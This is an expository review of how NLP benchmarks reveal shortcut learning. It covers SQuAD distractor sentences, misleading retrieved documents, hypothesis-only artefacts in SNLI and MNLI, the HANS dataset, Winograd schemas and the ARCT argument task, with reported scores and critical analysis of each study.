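
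Wang and Bansal repeated the experiment with a stronger system. They compared training on AddSent's distractors with training on more varied ones, which appeared at random places in the paragraph and used fake answers drawn from all of SQuAD. Items with distractors made up 20% of the training data in both cases. The table gives rounded F1 scores.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | Distractor at the end | At the start | At a random place | At the start, new fake answers |
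|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 85 | 42 | 41 | 40 | 42 |
| With AddSent distractors | 84 | 80 | 52 | 59 | 47 |
| With varied distractors | 83 | 77 | 77 | 76 | 77 |

The second row shows that position mattered most. Moving the distractor from the end to the start lowered the score by 28 points, and also changing the fake answers lowered it by only 5 more. With varied distractors, the system did about equally well on all four versions. It could no longer use position or a fixed list of names, so it must have learned something more general about which sentences to reject. But all four versions come from the same procedure, so success on them does not show how the system would handle other kinds of misleading sentences.

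In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) use retraining to diagnose why a system fails. They give a trained system further training on a small number of difficult items, then test it on both difficult and ordinary ones. If it does well on both, the original training data were probably too narrow. If nothing changes, the weakness is probably in the system's design. If it improves on the difficult items but gets worse on the ordinary ones, the two sets may call for conflicting rules. Jia and Liang's distractors gave the third result. Training BiDAF on 400 of them closed more than 60% of its gap between the two sets but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is again the distractors' fixed position, since a system that learns to ignore the last sentence will miss real answers there.

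The 2017 results show that these systems had not fully learned to read for an answer, but they don't show that the systems' designs made this impossible. Results were better with varied training, which suggests that SQuAD itself was much of the problem.

### Later systems on the same test

*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (2019) found that adversarial training of the kind used for images, with changes calculated from the gradient, improved ordinary reading scores but did not defend against AddSent. This is understandable, since that training works against oversensitivity, while the distractors exploit overstability.

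Better language models score higher on AddOneSent. *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation* (2023) reports F1 scores of 74.3 for a small version of BERT and 89.1 for the large version of DeBERTa, a later model. People scored 89.2 in the 2017 study, so AddOneSent no longer separates good systems from human readers.

Researchers still use AddSent as a test. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), a system's score rose from 85.5 to 90.7 on SQuAD and from 68.9 to 89.9 on AddSent after training that included adversarial examples. The small remaining gap between the two scores is good evidence that the system resists AddSent's own sentences. Given the result with AddSentMod, showing broader resistance would require a test with distractors of a different form and position.

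Another doubt is whether such sentences occur in real text. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, replaced SQuAD paragraphs with other versions from Wikipedia's edit history, keeping only questions whose answers were still in the text. Across sixteen systems of BERT's generation, the largest relative loss in F1 was 3.06%, and most losses were around 1%. Ordinary edits rarely imitate a question, so they seldom trigger the weakness AddSent was built to find. A system that is reliable on such text may still choose its answers partly by matching words.

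### Misleading documents in 2025 and 2026

The question has become practical again because many language models now answer from documents supplied by a search engine. Like AddSent's sentences, some of these documents are on the right topic but do not contain the answer. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly a given passage misleads a model. Training models on the most distracting passages made them up to 7.5% more accurate than ordinary training for this use. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) had already found that, on questions that combine facts from several documents, a second chain of facts could mislead GPT-4 when it pointed to a wrong answer that only a minor detail ruled out.

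Scores fall most when the added text is written to fit the question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of irrelevant text to eleven benchmarks. On MuSiQue, which also requires combining several facts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.3 with no added text, 85.0 with a random document, and 37.4 with a distractor that a language model had written for that question. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model from 2025, fell less, from 80.0 to 67.2, with distractors of the same kind. Lee and colleagues filtered out additions that helped with the answer. Additions that contradict the answer would also be unfair, so the meaning of the large drops depends on how many of those the filter caught.

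The headline loss of up to 80% is for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and is calculated from the harmonic mean of its scores on eleven benchmarks. A single very low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean, and this model fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one test of tool use. The ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%.

Real documents lower scores less. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) put the document with the answer among two or four others, either on the same topic or on unrelated topics. The two sets were about the same length, so a difference in scores should come from the topic. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 3.0 points lower with two related documents than with two unrelated ones, and 4.1 points lower with four. Its pooled difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016). The other two models, from Google and xAI,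 each did slightly better with the related documents in one of their two comparisons. With 270 questions, the study supports a small effect for gpt-5-mini but doesn't settle whether there is one for the other two models.

A few misleading passages can cause most of the harm that many would. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) kept the total length of the text fixed and varied the share of passages that were relevant to the question but did not answer it. In one setting, 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total performance loss occurred as that share rose from 0 to 10%. If each extra passage did equal harm, the figure would be 10%.

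They explain this by attention, the weights with which a model draws on different parts of its input. These weights add up to one, so passages compete for them. For a long text, the weight on the passage with the answer is roughly proportional to

1 / (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)),

where *k* is how many times more attention a misleading passage attracts than an ordinary one. With *k* = 50, raising *p* from 0 to 10% already removes 83% of the weight, and raising it to 100% removes 98%. Accuracy need not fall in proportion to attention, but the formula explains why the first misleading passages matter most. It also suggests a modern counterpart to word matching, since what makes a passage compete for attention is its resemblance to the question.

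### Replacing the entities in a document

A distractor cannot reveal that a model is giving the right answer from memory. This was a minor concern in 2017, but current language models were trained on most of Wikipedia and may be able to answer a question without the paragraph. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MemoReason* by replacing the people, places, companies, dates and numbers in a text with invented ones.

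The test uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, with twelve questions about each. Ten invented versions of each article give 12,000 items to compare with the 1,200 originals. Rules keep every altered text coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. An AI system drafted the questions and rules, and fifteen people checked them and corrected almost half of the question-answer pairs.

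For some questions, the answer changes with the document, as with the near misses described earlier, although much more of the text changes here. For others, the answer stays the same despite the new names and numbers. The rest have no answer in the document, and the model should indicate this.

All nine models lost accuracy on questions that required reasoning and whose answers changed. The losses ranged from 6.5 to 8.1 points, and all were statistically significant. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 1.5, and only three models lost significantly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model overall, lost 7.8 points when the answer changed and 1.7 when it stayed the same.

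Invented names might simply make a text harder to read. The second group of questions partly controls for this because it uses the same invented documents. However, a model that recognises the Apollo programme behind the invented names could still recall an unchanged answer, so a small loss in that group does not prove careful reading.

Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to the reasoning questions in the first group matched the answer for the original article. This suggests that the models seldom erred by ignoring the document and giving the real-world answer, which would be the plainest form of overstability. Familiar facts evidently help the models in some less direct way, perhaps by making the steps of the reasoning easier to follow or check, but the experiment does not show how.

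Accuracy fell as the share of replaced entities rose towards one half, then partly recovered as the documents became wholly invented. A half-altered article contradicts what the model has learned about the real people and places still named in it, whereas a fully invented article creates fewer such conflicts. Longer reasoning did not remove the accuracy gap between real and invented documents. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest.

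## Answers that half the input gives away: SNLI and MNLI, 2018 to 2019

A model may label an NLI item correctly without using the premise, just as it may answer a question from memory without using the document. In 2018, researchers found that simple classifiers could often do this on the two largest NLI benchmarks because of how people had written the hypotheses.

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) has about 570,000 sentence pairs, and its premises are captions of photographs. Crowdworkers saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three more to serve as hypotheses: one that was definitely true of the photograph (labeled "entailment"), one that might be true ("neutral") and one that was definitely false ("contradiction"). The Multi-Genre dataset (MNLI) came from a similar procedure, with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

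The writers knew the label before they wrote the sentence, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) describes how this affected their choice of words. For an entailed hypothesis, they made the caption vaguer, so that a dog became an "animal" and a guitar an "instrument". For a neutral one, they added a plausible detail, often an adjective such as "tall" or a purpose that the picture could not show. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "never", or said that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photograph.

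The instructions may have encouraged this. Their example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and the sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick". Both "animals" and "outdoors" were typical of entailed hypotheses. Length was also a clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer.

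### Guessing the label without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. The table compares both with a rule that always gives the most common label. MNLI has two test sets, one from the same genres as the training data and one from other genres. The neural network's MNLI scores are for the development sets, which are similar but have public labels.

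| Benchmark | Most common label | fastText, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

Some single words nearly determine the label. In the SNLI hypotheses that Poliak and colleagues counted, the label was contradiction every time "Nobody" appeared and 88% of the time "sleeping" did. But the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifiers must have combined many artefacts. No single word is as useful as "not" was in the invented benchmark described earlier.

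Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. The largest gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. For five others, people only judged pairs that a program had put together, and on three of these the model did no better than guessing the most common label.

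A hypothesis-only model can beat the baseline without using an artefact. On a dataset about the properties of people and things in events, the model scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%. One hypothesis stated that a Mr. Falls was sentient, which anyone could guess from knowledge of the world rather than from a writer's habits. On another dataset, the model seems to have used bad grammar, which was more common in hypotheses that did not follow from their premises. This is an artefact because grammar has nothing to do with entailment.

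### Does a given model use the shortcut?

The 67% on SNLI proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences could have learned the task instead of using the shortcut. To investigate, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test items into "Easy" ones, which fastText got right from the hypothesis alone, and "Hard" ones, which it got wrong, and tested three ordinary NLI models on both. On SNLI, the best model scored 93.4% on Easy items and 72.7% on Hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps.

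Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artefacts, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports. A model that always answered like fastText would score 0% on the Hard items, so a score of 72.7% means the model often used the premise. The gap of about 21 points could come from partial reliance on artefacts, and also from Hard items being more difficult for other reasons. For example, an item with a wrong gold label is more likely to end up among the Hard ones, where it lowers every model's score.

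Deleting the Easy items from a dataset does not solve the problem either. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a new artefact. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels, or using a model to flag suspicious items while people are still writing them. ANLI, a later dataset discussed below, used a model during the writing process in a similar way.

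A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of artefacts either, as Feng and colleagues demonstrate with artificial data. Suppose that each premise and each hypothesis ends with a full stop half the time, at random, and that the label is "entailment" whenever both sentences have a full stop or both lack one. The hypothesis alone then gives no information about the label, but a model that sees both sentences can get every item right from the punctuation alone. On SNLI, Feng and colleagues added trivial patterns from the premise to a hypothesis-only model, which then solved 15% of the Hard items.

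Another pattern in SNLI appears only when the hypothesis is compared with its premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. The three labels are about equally common, so a hypothesis that adds no new words is entailed about 96% of the time. Testing whether a model uses this pattern requires items whose hypotheses do not follow from the premise but reuse its words.

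### Replacing one word

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) took premises from SNLI's training data and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase in the premise. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar". The label for this pair is "contradiction" because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event and that the premise mentions what matters most in it. Three crowdworkers checked each pair. Every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training data, so none was new to the models.

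People found the new items easier than the SNLI test set, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% compared with 87.7%. Model accuracy dropped sharply, from 84.7% to 51.9% for the Decomposable Attention model and from 87.9% to 65.6% for ESIM, which reads each sentence in order. Since 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs are contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would have scored 87%. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues recommend using the set only in addition to the ordinary test.

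The models did very well on synonyms, where the right answer is "entailment". ESIM got 99.7% of these pairs right, but only 25.4% of pairs that swapped one country for another and 3.3% of pairs that swapped one planet for another. This suggests that the models tended to answer "entailment" when two sentences were almost the same, whatever the new word meant.

But the models were also missing information about word meanings. ESIM scored 40.2% on word pairs that had never appeared on opposite sides of a contradiction in its training data, 91.4% on pairs that had done so five to nine times, and 98.5% on pairs that had done so a hundred times or more. KIM, an extension of ESIM that also receives word relations from the lexical database WordNet, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%. A model that compares the sentences properly may still fail to recognize that "Mexico" and "Peru" exclude each other. The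 test therefore shows that the models hadn't fully learned the task, but it can't fully separate missing word knowledge from reliance on overlap.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested reliance on overlap more directly with the HANS dataset (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). They started from three rules that a model might plausibly learn from MNLI. For each rule, the table gives a case where it wrongly predicts that the premise entails the hypothesis. The last column counts the MNLI training items that support and contradict the rule.

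| Heuristic | A premise entails every... | Where it fails | MNLI items for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | hypothesis made only of words in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
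| Constituent | complete grammatical unit in the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. Even the 261 contradicting items are weak evidence against the overlap heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn a separate rule about negation for these and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

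McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each of the three heuristics, five where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. They filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, for 30,000 items in total. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just for being absurd. Where an item depended on how a verb can be used, they chose verbs that appeared at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so guessing would score 50%.

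They trained four models on MNLI: Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads words in sequence; SPINN, which also receives the grammatical structure of each sentence; and BERT. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | MNLI test | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
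|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The separate scores for the six groups show that BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, as the heuristics predict. Their average would be 55%, which looks like guessing.

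Crowdworkers also found HANS harder than MNLI, averaging 76% compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97%. But the crowdworkers' accuracy was about the same on entailed items (75%) as on the others (77%), so general difficulty would not explain why the models got nearly all the entailed items right and nearly all the others wrong.

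Joshi and colleagues' objection that such items also test knowledge of passives doesn't explain the pattern either. BERT got almost every entailed passive right and almost every non-entailed one wrong. It also scored 0% on grammatically ordinary pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Other research had found that the same version of BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. So BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed, but training on MNLI had not taught it to use it for inference.

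### Adding HANS-like items to the training data

To test whether MNLI's lack of counterexamples caused the failure, McCoy and colleagues made 30,000 new items from the same templates, equal to about 8% of MNLI's training set, and retrained the models with these items added. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups of HANS, and its MNLI score stayed about the same, so better training data was enough for it to pass the test. Decomposable Attention still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap items right, partly because its design ignores word order.

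BERT could still have passed by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers left some types of item out of the added data and tested the model on those types. BERT got every subject-object swap right even when it had seen none in the added data. But when they left out the entailed passives, its score on them fell to 0%, from 100% before any extra training. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise means "non-entailment". Training with the distractors added to SQuAD had also taught a model a new shortcut.

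The retrained BERT also improved on a dataset with different words and a construction not found in HANS, comparisons such as "X is not more nasty than Y". Its accuracy on non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short ones, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The model had learned something more general than the templates but did not apply it reliably.

### One hundred runs of one model

These results for BERT came from single training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

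On the MNLI development set, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the items, and there were 526 items that every run got wrong. On the non-entailed overlap items in HANS, however, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On subject-object swaps it ranged from 0% to 66%, so the original 0% is a result for one trained network rather than for BERT in general.

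MNLI can't distinguish these networks because the overlap heuristic fails on so few of its items. The training set has 261 such items out of 392,702, or 0.07%. If the development set has the same share, only six or seven of its 9,815 items contradict the heuristic. A network that got all of them wrong would lose 0.07 points, while the 100 runs differed by up to 1.2 points. Training on MNLI likewise does little to steer a network away from the heuristic, so small random differences can determine which rule it learns.

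McCoy and colleagues explain the variation by the shape of the training loss. Many settings of the weights give an equally low loss on MNLI, and chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work on the same 100 networks, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this explanation. It found that the networks that did better on the overlap items and those that failed lie in separate basins. Basins are regions of low loss, and gradually changing the weights to get from one to another means passing through settings with a higher loss.

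The earlier criticism of BERT still holds despite the variation between runs. Even the best run scored little better than guessing on the non-entailed overlap items, and no run got more than 14% of the non-entailed subsequence items or 24% of the non-entailed constituent items right. But because runs vary, a difference between two designs on HANS may come from luck in training unless researchers train each design several times.

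### Hypotheses written by language models

Language models can now write training data more cheaply than crowdworkers, but their hypotheses often give away the label too. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4 and the open models Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. They then trained a BERT classifier on each model's hypotheses without the premises. The classifiers reached 96% accuracy on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on those written by people.

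GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, nearly a quarter of the contradictions it wrote for the training set. The individual items were still mostly sound. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 of GPT-4's pairs and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than the 92.7% for human-written SNLI pairs.

The models' artefacts also resembled those in human-written hypotheses. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than its score on other human-written ones. The example in the instructions may again be part of the cause. "Outdoors" became a sign of entailment in all three models' output, and "couch" became a sign of contradiction in Mistral's.

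Instead of changing the data, one can try to stop a model from learning the artefacts in it. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, first trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and then used its confidence *c* in its own answer to weight each training item by

1 / (*c*^*λ* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a small constant and *λ* is 1.5. An item on which the hypothesis-only model is 40% confident then counts about 3.4 times as much as one on which it is 90% confident. With this weighting, a small language model's accuracy on SNLI went from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the share of its answers that matched the hypothesis-only model's fell from 49.85% to 45.0%.

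This is weak evidence that the model relied less on artefacts. Even a perfect model would agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter is right, so most of the agreement need not come from a shortcut. Mathew gives two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 45.8% and 57.7%. The higher one can't be right for this comparison, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would then have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of the items. Tests on specially written items are more relevant. The weighting raised accuracy on those by 1.6 to 3.3 points, though the model still had trouble with negation and numbers.

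## Paired items in which one word reverses the answer: Winograd schemas and argument reasoning

Test writers can keep a single word from giving away the answer by writing items in pairs that share almost all their words but have opposite answers. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a test made of such pairs. One of its sentences is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", and the question is what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big".

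They call such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained one. The two sentences differ only in the special word, which reverses the answer. They wanted a replacement for the Turing Test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation and can do so with evasive small talk. A schema has one right answer, and a non-expert can mark it. They expected that a program would need background knowledge to find the answer, for example that a thing doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

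### What the pairing rules out

A program taking the test sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun would give the same answer to either sentence, and that answer is right for only one of them, so its expected score is 50%. The same is true of any rule that ignores the special word.

Pairing does not stop a program from using a rule based on the special word. Levesque and colleagues give the example "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", where the other version has "slow". A program could get both versions right using only the fact that "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. They therefore advised writers to replace the racecar with a delivery truck, or to use people's names, which have no such associations. They thought a carefully written set would be "Google-proof", as long as nobody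 had posted the answers on the web.

It turned out to be hard to write schemas that can't be solved by word association. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, managed about three an hour. They also cite a 2018 analysis by Trichelair and colleagues, who found that simple word statistics could solve 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard collection, or 13.6%. In one of these, a tree has crashed through a roof, and the speaker has to "get it repaired". Since people often repair roofs and rarely repair trees, a program can choose the roof without understanding the accident. A program that solved all 37 by association and guessed at the other 236 would score about 57%.

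Counting correct answers sentence by sentence can hide this weakness. One schema that its authors rejected reads "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite foolish", with "worthless" replacing "foolish" in the other version. The phrase "foolish mistake" is common, so association solves the first version, but a program might have to guess at the second. Over many schemas like this, it would get 75% of the sentences right but both sentences right in only 50% of the pairs. In general, if a program gets a share *a* of the sentences right, the share of pairs it gets fully right can be as low as 2*a* − 1 (or zero, if *a* is below one half). A program that always gives the same answer to both versions gets half the sentences right and no complete pair.

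### How language models passed the test

In the only Winograd schema competition, held in 2016, six systems answered 60 pronoun questions taken from existing texts, and the best scored 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that the first system to beat chance on the schemas themselves scored 57.1% in 2018. A system could score about the same by using word association to answer 37 sentences and guessing on the rest. The score is also weak evidence of any skill because the collection is so small. Trichelair and colleagues calculated that the best of ten random programs would score above 55% more than a third of the time.

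Language models pretrained on large amounts of text then improved quickly on Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues reached 72.5% in May 2019, and in November Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90.1% with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. People score around 95%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues had also built WinoGrande, a much larger collection that copies the paired design. Crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and an algorithm filtered them. Kocijan and colleagues consider many of its schemas flawed by the original standards. The paired design can still improve training data, because a rule that ignores the special word gets one sentence wrong in every pair with opposite answers. But if a filter removes one sentence of a pair, a model can again learn such a rule from the other.

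Simple association cannot account for the 90.1%, because even a model that got all 37 associative sentences right would need about 89% of the others to reach that score. Kocijan and colleagues cite three explanations that Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021: lax scoring, artefacts remaining in the data, and knowledge leaked from the models' training text. When Elazar and colleagues corrected for these, language models' performance dropped significantly. Leakage is plausible because the collection has been on the web for years, so the condition that nobody had posted the answers no longer held. Davis wrote 60 more schemas in 2015 and never published them. Comparing a model's scores on the two sets would help show how much the public copies affect its performance.

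Davis and Morgenstern, who helped create the test, are among those who declared it defeated. They and their co-authors conclude that solving Winograd schemas is not a substitute for measuring common-sense reasoning. They concede that critics had predicted this. Douglas Hofstadter, for example, wrote to Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever tricks for this one narrow problem. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* likewise concludes that a program can exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence the test was meant to require.

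These conclusions combine two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the models found the right noun by a shortcut, which the drop in the corrected experiments supports. The second is that even a program that resolves pronouns properly may lack common sense in general. This would hold even if no model had used a shortcut, because the benchmark's few hundred sentences cover only a small part of what people know.

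### Choosing the missing step in an argument

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which Habernal and colleagues published in 2018, also has two opposed answers and allowed a more direct test of what a model had learned. Each item gives a claim and a reason for it, and the model has to choose between two further statements. The warrant makes the reason support the claim, while the alternative warrant makes the same reason support the opposite claim.

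For instance, the reason "it is raining" supports the claim "you should take an umbrella" if the warrant is that getting wet is bad. If the warrant is that getting wet is good, the rain is a reason to leave the umbrella at home. People seldom state warrants because everyone takes them for granted, so ARCT supplies them and tests only whether a model can choose the one that fits.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained the large version of BERT on ARCT 20 times. The best run scored 77.0% on the test set, compared with averages of 79.8% for people without training in the task and 90.9% for trained people. Only one system in an earlier competition had exceeded 60%. Niven and Kao were suspicious because nobody had given BERT the knowledge that the arguments seemed to require, such as how web redirects bear on whether a company is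 a monopoly.

### Measuring how useful a cue is

They looked for words in the warrants that predicted the answer and defined three measures for such a cue. Suppose there are *n* items and the cue *k* is the word "not".

- The applicability *α*ₖ is the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains *k*.
- The productivity *π*ₖ is the share of those items in which the warrant containing *k* is the correct one.
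- The coverage *ξ*ₖ is *α*ₖ/*n*, the share of all items in which the cue applies.

If both warrants contain "not", or neither does, the word cannot help to choose between them. A rule that picks the warrant with the cue when it can, and guesses otherwise, has an expected score of

*ξ*ₖ*π*ₖ + (1 − *ξ*ₖ)/2.

In an invented dataset of ten items, six have "not" only in the correct warrant, two have it only in the wrong one, and in the other two the word doesn't distinguish the warrants. The applicability of "not" is 8, its productivity is 6/8 = 75% and its coverage is 8/10 = 80%. A model that picked the warrant with "not" where the word distinguishes them, and guessed on the other two items, would be expected to score 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2/2 = 70% without using the claims or reasons.

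In ARCT as a whole, "not" has 61% productivity and 64% coverage, so the rule would score about 57%. On the test set, productivity drops to 52% and the rule's score to about 52%, so "not" alone explains very little of BERT's 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in pairs such as "will not". They also found that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did, which suggests it had learned when to ignore the word and use other cues.

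Withholding parts of the item gives better evidence, as the hypothesis-only tests did for NLI. BERT models trained and tested on the warrants alone reached 71.2%, although there is no argument to complete without a claim or a reason. The best runs scored 75.0% with the reason added and 73.2% with the claim added instead. Niven and Kao add the gains of four and two points to the 71 and get 77, so they conclude that cues explain BERT's entire performance.

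This sum is less convincing than it looks because it uses the best of many runs and the two gains could overlap. The medians don't add up in the same way. They are 67.5% for the warrants alone, 57.4% for the warrants with the reason, 50.3% for the warrants with the claim and 71.2% for all three together. Some of the warrant-only score may also come from knowledge of the world. Someone who saw only "Other search engines do not redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google" could guess that the true statement is the correct warrant. That would still be a shortcut, since the task is to find the statement that fits the argument, but it wouldn't rely on patterns in the wording. The best warrant-only score, 71%, does establish that a model could get most of the way to BERT's score without seeing the reason or the claim.

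### Balancing the cues with mirrored items

ARCT's design made it possible to remove these cues without rewriting the warrants. The alternative warrant already supports the opposite claim, so negating the claim makes the alternative warrant correct. Niven and Kao added a copy of every item to the dataset, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. The table paraphrases one of their examples.

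| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Correct warrant | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google |
| Wrong warrant | Every rival search engine sends its users to Google | Rival search engines do not send their users to Google |

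The warrant with "not" is correct in the original item and wrong in the mirrored one, and the same reversal happens in every item where the cue applies. This reversal has the following effect in the invented dataset.

| | Ten original items | Ten mirrored items | All twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct warrant has "not" | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Only the wrong warrant has "not" | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Both or neither | 2 | 2 | 4 |
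| Productivity | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Coverage | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected score of the "not" rule | 70% | 30% | 50% |

The coverage stays the same, but the cue no longer predicts the correct answer. The same is true of every cue in the warrants, including ones that nobody has found. A rule that uses only the two warrants must choose the same one in the original and mirrored versions of an item, because the warrants are the same. The correct answer differs between the versions, so the rule gets exactly one of them right, and its accuracy over all the pairs is 50%. A rule that also uses the reason has the same limit, since the reason doesn't change either.

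Mirroring does not rule out shortcuts that compare the claim with the warrants. For example, a model could choose the warrant with "not" when the claim contains "not", and the other warrant when it doesn't. This rule gives the right answer to both versions of the Google item without using any information about monopolies. With only the claims and warrants from the balanced data, BERT scored at most 51.8%, so it showed no sign of having found a useful rule of this kind.

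### The fall to chance

All models scored at about chance on the balanced test set. BERT averaged 50% and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

Versions of the article differ on whether the models that scored 53% had trained on the original or the balanced data. In the first version, they were BERT models trained from scratch on the balanced data, and models trained on the original data did worse than chance. In a revised version from September 2019, the 53% comes from models trained on the original data, and a footnote adds that training on the negated data does produce scores above chance. The arithmetic fits the revised account better, because a model that had learned only warrant cues would score 50% on the whole balanced set, not less.

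On the revised account, BERT had learned a shortcut from the original training data but could learn something more useful from the balanced data. Its failure on HANS likewise came largely from its training data. But an above-chance score on balanced ARCT would not prove that the model had learned to follow arguments, because it could still be using rules that compare the claim with the warrants.

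The fall might instead be explained by trouble with negation, a known difficulty for models of that period. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to complete simple deductive arguments, and found that it had more trouble with new argument patterns when they involved negation. On some of these, even a model trained on all eight basic patterns produced substantially more wrong conclusions than right ones.

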